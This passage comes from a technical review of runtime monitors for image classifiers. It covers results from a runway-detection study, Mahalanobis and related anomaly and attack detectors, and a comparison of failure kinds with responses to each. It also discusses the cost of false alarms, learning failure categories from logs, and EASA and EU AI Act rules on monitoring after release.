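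Dario and colleagues applied the method to the logits of each rectangle that the network drew, and built the boxes from correct detections only.

### Safety gained and answers lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three scores for comparing monitors. In the simple version used for the runway test, each is a share of all the images:

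- Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without a monitor. The general version can give more weight to dangerous errors, since missing a pedestrian in the road matters more than missing one on the pavement. It can also give a monitor a negative safety gain if the monitor's alarms cause danger.

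The test used 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. Dario and colleagues counted the whole image as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a rectangle in the wrong place. The overlap between the network's rectangle and the correct one had to be at least 70% of the total area the two covered, which is strict enough that a small displacement counts as an error. For example, if two squares 10 units wide are offset by 2 units along one side, they overlap by 80 out of 120 square units, or 67%.

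Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, or about 447. The three monitors together rejected 215 of these and accepted the other 232. They also rejected 688 of the 1,765 images that the network got right. The last column of the table is calculated from the three scores.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
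| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

The three monitors together cut the hazard almost in half, but mostly by rejecting 41% of the images, so that the system answered less often. Rejecting the same number at random would have lowered the hazard to 0.120, not far from the 0.105 they achieved. When the system did answer, it was wrong 17.7% of the time, down from 20.2% without the monitors.

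The network was wrong on about 38% of the images the OMS monitor rejected, compared with 22% for each of the ODD and OOD monitors. Since it was wrong on 20% of all the images, an alarm from the ODD or OOD monitor was almost no evidence of an error. In particular, the network was nearly as accurate outside the landing cone as inside it. An operator may still want to reject images from outside the cone, because the system was not intended to work there. In that case, the availability lost to the ODD monitor is less of a drawback than it appears.

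Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors are complementary because their separate safety gains nearly add up when they are combined. The monitors do not simply repeat one another's alarms, but this result is weak evidence that each catches its own kind of failure, since monitors that rejected images at random would also show gains that nearly add up. Three monitors that each picked images independently, with the same individual gains, would together have caught 51% of the errors, while the three monitors tested caught 48%.

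### Results on damaged images

A second test gives better evidence. Dario and colleagues damaged the 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels, using methods from the ImageNet-C benchmark. They left out the ODD monitor because the damage doesn't change the aircraft's recorded position. The table shows some of the results.

| Damage | Hazard without monitor | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
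|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| Light Gaussian noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Heavy brightening | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |

Gaussian noise adds a random change to every pixel, as a faulty sensor might. Under heavy noise, the OOD monitor removed the entire hazard of 0.816 by rejecting every image, including the 18.4% that the network got right. The OMS monitor removed only 0.047. Rejecting every image is reasonable when the network is nearly useless, but the OOD monitor also rejected almost every image with light noise, although the network was still right on 68% of them. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71%.

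The OMS monitor did worse than chance under heavy noise. It rejected 46% of the images that the network got right and 6% of those it got wrong, so the network was less likely to be wrong on a rejected image than on an accepted one. This is probably because the monitor checks the rectangles the network draws. If noise hides the runway completely, the network may draw none, leaving the monitor nothing to check. Dario and colleagues give the more general explanation that damage to the image also disturbs a monitor that depends on the network.

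The OOD monitor mostly missed frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, until it was severe. At the medium level, the monitor rejected about as many images as it did with no damage, although the network's error rate almost doubled. This blur probably changes the four measured properties too little. Adding the OMS monitor helped here, raising the safety gain from 0.060 to 0.112.

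Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rates on damaged images because such damage is rare, but its rarity also makes the rate on ordinary images matter more. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images have heavy noise and the rest resemble the undamaged test set. The OOD monitor would catch about 488 errors, 82 of them on noisy images, and reject about 1,500 correct answers. The OMS monitor would catch about 401 errors and reject about 660 correct answers. Wider ranges might let the OOD monitor still catch most of those 82 errors while rejecting far fewer correct answers.

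The experiment supports using an input check for severe noise and a different check for errors on clear images. It can't show how well three good monitors would work together, because the ones tested were deliberately simple. It used one small detector, YOLOv5-n, and only synthetic images. The monitors also rejected different shares of the undamaged images, from 11% to 21%, which makes them harder to compare fairly. Dario and colleagues say availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

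The experiments did not include attacks or backdoors. The paper counts attacks as errors for the OMS monitor to catch, but the results don't show that it would. An attack that changes each pixel by a few brightness steps would barely affect the four image properties and would not affect the aircraft's position.

### One score for unfamiliar images and attacks

According to Dario and colleagues, most methods called OOD detectors are really OMS monitors, because they read the network's activations or outputs. An unusual activation may mean that the image is unfamiliar or that the network has misread a familiar one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases. For example, Henzinger and colleagues designed their boxes to detect objects from unknown classes, but the runway experiment uses them to detect errors.

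Other researchers have hoped to turn this ambiguity into an advantage, since a score that reacts to several kinds of failure might replace several monitors. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed such a score based on Mahalanobis distance. For each class *c*, they average the activations of its training images to get a centre $\mu_c$. They also compute one matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how much the activations vary around these centres and how they vary together. If $f(x)$ is the list of activations for a new image, its score is

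$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This score is minus the squared distance to the nearest centre, measured in units of the normal spread. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest centre is (0, 0). An image at (2, 0) has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1. An image at (0, 2) has the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but its squared distance in these units is 4/0.25 = 16, because the second activation rarely varies that much.

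Lee and colleagues computed the score at several layers and combined the results with adjustable weights. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the combined score detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.899 for softmax confidence. Its AUROC on four kinds of attack ranged from 0.916 to 0.999.

However, they set the weights using examples of the failure they wanted to detect. When they instead used only images from a simple one-step attack, the AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.781 on another attack, DeepFool, and from 0.984 to 0.844 on house numbers shown to a CIFAR-100 network. The method was therefore closer to a recipe for building several detectors than to a single detector for all failures. Its main tests also did not include ordinary mistakes.

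Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) tested the score on all three in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. The table gives AUROC for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The weights in the column for several layers come from a different set of unfamiliar images or from different attacks, as they would when engineers cannot predict the failure. MACS is Capelli and colleagues' own method.

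| Failure | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, several layers | MACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 0.90 | 0.72 | not reported | 0.87 |
| Unfamiliar: scenes | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Unfamiliar: house numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Attack: BIM | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Attack: Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Attack: DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
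| Attack: PGD | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means the monitor rated almost every scene as more familiar than the familiar photographs. The same method reached 0.99 with weights fitted to scenes instead of house numbers. On ordinary errors, even the last-layer version did much worse than softmax confidence, and on an older network, VGG16, it scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

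*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) offers a reason for this weakness. The score detected unfamiliar images and attacks about as well when it was modified to ignore the classes, which suggests that it does not depend on the network's confidence in its label. A photograph of a cat that lies halfway between "cat" and "dog" may produce normal activations overall, even though the network is likely to misclassify it.

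The score also depends heavily on the network. In *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), it missed 31.3% of the unlisted objects in NINCO with one accurate vision transformer and 58.2% with another. In the second, the overall size of the activations varied far more between images than the method assumes. Images with small activations were scored as familiar whatever they showed, even plain black ones. Scaling every list of activations to length 1 before computing the distance lowered the miss rate consistently across 44 networks. Müller and Hein meant this correction to improve the detection of unfamiliar images, not of ordinary errors.

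MACS was steadier, never falling below 0.85 in the table, but softmax confidence is better at ranking ordinary errors. MACS groups the activations in each layer, uses the groups to estimate likely labels, and compares the pattern of these estimates across layers with the typical pattern for the predicted label. The attacks in these tests targeted the classifier, not the monitor, so the attack results are optimistic.

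### Joint frameworks and activation spectra

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) also combines evidence from many layers, but uses different final scores for attacks and for unfamiliar images. At each layer, the method finds the training images with the most similar activations and counts their labels. For each class, including the predicted one, it then calculates a p-value that measures how typical these counts are of that class. A low p-value means that few normal images of that class have label counts this unusual.

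An attacked photograph of a dog that the network labels "ship" should look odd for a ship but normal for a dog. The score for attacks is therefore the logarithm of the highest p-value among the other classes divided by the p-value for the predicted class. An unlisted object need not look normal for any class, so the score for unfamiliar images uses only the predicted class. With invented p-values, the two scores behave like this:

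| Image | p-value, predicted class | Highest p-value, other classes | Attack score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.2 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary error | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attacked image | 0.01 | 0.50 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Unlisted object | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

The OOD score detects both the attack and the unlisted object but barely separates an ordinary error from a correct answer. The attack score separates the error from the correct answer better, but it is much lower for the unlisted object than for the attack.

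Raghuram and colleagues' detector outperformed five others on almost every attack, including one they designed to defeat methods like theirs. On unfamiliar images, it did better than the two other methods trained without examples of failures. Mahalanobis distance, which used unfamiliar images from other classes in training, did better still.

More recent work tries to detect failures from the frequencies of a network's activations. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* trains a monitor on ordinary errors, shifted or noisy images, and attacks, but reports results only for ordinary errors on CIFAR-10. The monitor's AUROC was 0.50, 0.91 and 0.96 in three training runs, an average of 0.79. An engineer who trained it only once could therefore get a monitor that does no better than guessing.

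The comparison with other methods is also doubtful. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 0.505 in this test, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained 0.93 on CIFAR-10 with another network. The frequency pattern is weak. The average change between layers was 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. That difference alone would give an AUROC of roughly 0.54. Much of the monitor's success may come from other statistics, because removing one of the two frequency measurements raised its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.96 in one run.

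Combining several signals is another way to cover more failures. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy, the distance to the boundary between labels, and how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. Gursoy and Mansard compared it with 15 other detectors on four ImageNet networks, using unfamiliar images and images altered by ten kinds of attack. For three detectors that compare activations with the training data, AUROC was 0.26 to 0.28 lower on attacked images than on unfamiliar ones. For TriScore, it was 0.17 lower. TriScore had the best average AUROC on attacks for every network, but that average was only 0.62 to 0.72. On unfamiliar images, seven of the other detectors did better.

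TriScore must process each image three times, and an attacker who knows how it works can still evade it.

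## What the failures share and what response each needs

The designer of a monitor must decide which failures it should detect and how to respond to an alarm. The table compares the seven cases on both points.

| Failure | Cause | Does anyone intend it? | Where a sign appears | When people can catch it | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted object or meaningless image | Training covered nothing like it | Usually not | Input, activations or output, depending on the image | In use, image by image | Reject it or pass it to a person; add a label later |
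| Glare, fog or dust | The camera has a poor view | No | Input; average confidence over many frames | In use, ideally before an obstacle comes into view | Slow down, use another sensor or restrict operating conditions |
| Confident mistake on a clear photograph | The network learned an imperfect rule | No | Output, for some mistakes; otherwise only across many cases | In use, or later in a checked sample | Pass doubtful images to a person; use a better network |
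| Shortcut | A detail predicted the label in training | No | Only across many cases, compared by group or site | Before release, by audit | Retrain, then measure accuracy at each site |
| Unplanned feature, such as CLIP's reading of words | Training rewarded an ability nobody asked for | No, but people can exploit it | Activations, for someone who knows what to look for; input, for written words | Before release, by studying the network | Suppress the feature or check the input for it |
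| Small deliberate change | The network relies on faint patterns | Yes | Input or activations, unless the attacker hides it | Before release, by attacking the system | Train on altered images; compare answers with outside information |
| Backdoor | Somebody tampered with the model or its training | Yes | Weights or training data; output, once the trigger appears | Before use | Withdraw the model |

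In all seven cases the classifier returns an ordinary label from its list, so the failure can't be detected from the label alone. A runtime monitor is the main defence in the first two rows and a partial one in the third. In the other four, most of the useful work happens before release.

### Cases that fit more than one row

Suppose a shop uses CLIP to recognise fruit and vegetables at the till. One customer reuses a bag with "onions" written on it, and CLIP labels the apples inside as onions. Another customer writes "onions" on a bag of apples on purpose, because onions are cheaper. The two images can be identical, so a monitor that examines one image at a time can't distinguish the accident from the fraud. Painting over the writing in the image and classifying it again works equally well for both.

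Many purchases together may reveal intent. If accidental errors are as likely to raise the price as to lower it, the chance that at least 19 out of 20 favour the customer is about 1 in 50,000, so a shop that found this pattern would have good reason to suspect fraud. It would also have to test its monitor differently, because people who profit from an error will keep trying new words until one works.

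A shortcut can become a security problem without any change in the network. One classifier used a copyright tag to recognise horses, and anyone who learns of the tag can add it to other pictures, much as they would use a backdoor trigger. Retraining the network to ignore the tag fixes both the shortcut and the security problem, so the developer doesn't need to find out first whether anyone has exploited it. The fault's origin does matter when deciding whether to trust the company that trained the network. A tag that came with public photographs is no reason to distrust the company, but a planted trigger casts doubt on every model it supplies.

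Stickers on a stop sign can be unfamiliar to the classifier and also the work of an attacker. A detector of unfamiliar images may catch them, and the car can then slow down as it would for any unfamiliar image, whoever put them there. But a detection rate measured on ordinary graffiti does not apply to stickers designed to evade the detector, so engineers can test the detector as if an attacker had made every sticker.

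### Intent, cause or place of detection

Published groupings based on intent follow an old division in engineering. Mohseni and colleagues note that engineering guidelines separate safety hazards, such as natural disturbances, from security hazards, in which somebody exploits a weakness to cause harm. Yet their survey includes defences against attacks among the ways to make a component dependable, whatever the attacker's role. Intent mainly determines whether a designer should test a monitor on a fixed set of images or against people who are trying to defeat it. Sorting by intent also hides large differences in what a monitor can detect. Fog and shortcuts are both unintended, but fog changes the whole picture, while a shortcut that still works produces no error.

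The cause of a failure is a better guide to the remedy, which might be cleaning a dirty lens or adding a missing label. However, the cause is often unknown when a monitor raises an alarm, because fog, an object with no matching label and an attack can all produce unusual activations.

The most useful starting point for a monitor's designer is where signs of a failure appear, because that determines what the monitor has to read. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues propose a similar procedure, in which designers list what the system must achieve, then identify the inputs, intermediate results and outputs where a failure could prevent it. Designers add a monitor only where an analysis of likely threats shows a need, since monitoring everything would take too much computation. The paper illustrates the procedure with a design for diagnosing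 heart disease but does not test it, so the case for it rests on earlier studies of individual monitors.

Sorting by place has two weaknesses of its own. The plan can miss a failure that leaves no sign in any single image, so the table includes signs that appear only across many cases. An alarm from the activations also isn't enough to determine what the system should do next, so the designer has to go back to the likely causes and find a response that is safe for all of them.

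### Responses to an alarm

Most studies of monitors stop at raising an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues found that researchers seldom investigate what should follow it.

Rejecting the image is the simplest response, but it is possible only if the system can go without an answer. A clinic can take another photograph, but a car approaching a junction still has to do something. Rejection also means lost service, and the loss can be large. The three runway monitors together rejected 41% of the images. Sometimes a system can give a less specific answer instead. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a classifier that can't distinguish a car from a truck could answer "vehicle". If "car" has a probability of 48% and "truck" 45%, the broader label has 93%. This helps when the likely labels are related, but not when the object belongs to none of them.

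Passing the image to a person works only if there is time and the person can see more than the network. It works well for small deliberate changes, because the altered image still looks normal to people, but not for thick fog, where the reviewer sees the same grey picture as the network. A driver may also have too little time to react, as in the Tesla crashes where the warnings came late.

People also make mistakes when they review a system's answers. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, points out that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. The wording of the question put to reviewers also affects their answers, as it did for the raters of the CATS4ML photographs. A reviewer who labels the image before seeing the network's answer gives a more independent check, though this takes longer than approving or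 rejecting a suggestion.

A fallback can act faster than a person. Ferreira and colleagues describe a system that switches from a high-performance learned controller to a simpler, safer one when it detects unsafe behaviour. This is hard to do in systems that rely on vision, because the simpler controller still needs the locations of pedestrians. A backup sensor or a second network can sometimes supply that information. If the monitor can identify the cause, software may also be able to repair the image, for example by removing haze.

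*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) demonstrates a fallback with a simulated office robot. The robot's usual controller treated a glass door as an open passage. A monitor detected that the situation was similar to earlier failures and switched to a planner based on geometry, which avoided the collision. This single demonstration shows that such a switch can work, but not how often it does.

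A backup adds little if it fails in the same situations as the main system. Suppose each fails on 1% of images. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of images. If the backup also fails on half of the images the main system gets wrong, both fail on 0.5%, 50 times as often. In its guidance, EASA therefore asks developers to check that the errors of supposedly independent components are uncorrelated.

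Restricting operating conditions prevents some failures. It works when engineers can measure the conditions without relying on the network, as the runway system did with the aircraft's position. Ferreira and colleagues add that checks on the input are effective only if the network is reliable within its permitted conditions. Restrictions also prevent the network from being used in places where it might have worked, as the runway detector usually did outside its landing cone.

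Retraining can prevent similar failures later, but it cannot help with the image that raised the alarm. It requires correctly labeled examples of the failure, and the choice of examples matters. Gupta and colleagues gave their office robot 40,000 extra training samples from places that resembled its known failures, such as featureless walls and thin objects. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples collected evenly across the environment reduced it only to 34%.

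Training on new classes can make a network forget old ones, so developers have to repeat the original tests and redo the setup of any monitor that uses the network's activations. If they collect only the images that raised alarms, the new training set will lack the failures the monitor missed. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend logging everything the system processes so that people can find those failures later.

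Aviation rules may not allow a network to keep learning while in use. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation trade press, quotes EASA as saying its proposed framework prevents "adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". Developers would then have to retrain the network separately and release it as a new version.

Withdrawing the model is the most disruptive response because it removes the correct answers along with the wrong ones. It is justified when nobody can tell which answers are still reliable, such as after someone discovers a backdoor. An organisation can withdraw a model much sooner if it keeps an earlier trusted version or has staff who can do the task by hand.

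### Ninety-five true alarms among fifty thousand

False alarms become a much bigger problem when failures are very rare. Suppose that a classifier processes 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are anomalous, and that a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The monitor raises

$$0.95 \times 100 = 95 \text{ true alarms} \qquad 0.05 \times 999{,}900 = 49{,}995 \text{ false alarms}$$

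Only one alarm in 527 is true. If a person spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them all takes 417 hours, or more than four hours for every anomaly found.

A higher detection rate would hardly change this, because catching all 100 anomalies would add only five true alarms and remove no false ones. Half of the alarms would be true only if the false alarm rate fell to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 acceptable images. That rate is also hard to confirm, since an engineer would need to test about 32,000 acceptable images without a false alarm to be 95% confident of having reached it.

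A second monitor can check the images that the first one flags. If it has the same two rates and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, 90 true alarms and 2,500 false ones remain, so about one alarm in 29 is true. The improvement is smaller if both monitors use the same activations, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on the response. There are 526 false alarms for each true one, so, assuming the response always prevents the harm, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if preventing one failure is worth more than about 526 needless responses. If retaking a photograph of a retina takes a nurse one minute, preventing a failure has to be worth about nine hours of the nurse's time. A missed case of serious eye disease could easily justify that. Braking hard on a motorway is harder to justify because each needless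 stop could cause a crash.

Knowing when an error would matter can also reduce the number of alarms that need a response. Ferreira and colleagues describe research on an obstacle detector whose errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. If 2% of the million images came from such situations, and the system ignored alarms from the rest, about 1,000 false alarms would remain. If anomalies were equally common in all situations, the share of alarms that were true would stay the same, but the system would respond far less often.

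### Categories learned from failure logs

Another way to improve a monitor is to tell it how the system has failed before. Gupta and colleagues used language models to sort recorded failures into categories that nobody had defined in advance:

1. Take the images from just before and after each failure, leaving out near-duplicates.
2. Ask a vision-language model to describe what happened and suggest a cause.
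3. Ask a language model to group the explanations into named categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merge the results.
4. Assign each failure to the categories that fit it best.

The method was applied to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, and to collisions of the simulated office robot. The driving categories included rear-end collisions and failures due to poor visibility. The robot categories included thin protruding objects and misjudged gaps.

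For the monitor, Gupta and colleagues gave a language model that can process images the recent frames and asked it to judge whether a failure was likely. They compared versions with and without the list of categories. The table gives F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true alarms}}{2 \times \text{true alarms} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed failures}}$$

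| Test | F1 without categories | F1 with categories |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, same collection of videos | 54.1% | 71.4% |
| Driving, another collection | 69.6% | 77.9% |
| Office robot, same building | 67.4% | 77.2% |
| Office robot, another building | 40.5% | 50.0% |

The categories helped in all four tests. They lengthened the average warning time from 0.47 to 0.61 seconds for driving and from 0.76 to 1.21 seconds for the robot. A conventional classifier trained on labelled collisions did slightly better than the language model in the original building, with an F1 of 78.8%, but reached only 22.4% in the other building. General descriptions of past failures therefore seem to carry over to new places better than patterns learned from one set of images.

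A warning of 0.61 seconds is still far shorter than the 4.1 seconds the driver needed in the earlier stopping example. An automatic system could make more use of it than the driver could.

F1 also depends on how common failures are in the test. The monitor from the rare-failure example would have an F1 of 95% on 100 anomalous and 100 ordinary images, but 0.4% on the million images in that example, with the same detection and false alarm rates. The gains in the table may therefore not carry over to a system that seldom fails.

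The categories are only as reliable as the explanations they are based on. In a separate test on kitchen robots, a language model judged that 76% of the explanations for simulated failures agreed with those of human experts, compared with 57% of the explanations for real failures. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible explanation can be wrong and that there is no single correct set of categories.

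The study did not test image classifiers, and the dashcam videos show cars driven by people. Extending the method to classifiers would raise another problem, because a wrong label may be harder to notice than a collision. The logs would contain only the mislabelled images that somebody had found, so they would hold no evidence of a shortcut that still works or a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

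### European rules on monitoring after release

Some signs of failure appear only across many cases, so somebody has to keep collecting data after release. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to decide in advance which data an aircraft or air traffic system will record. They should also set measures, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether the design assumptions still hold. The records should cover near misses as well as accidents, and should reveal gradual declines in performance and changes in operating conditions.

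This guidance is not yet binding law. On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and on 3 June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its guidance.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component of a product, to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, shows that most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026 but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by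 October 2026.
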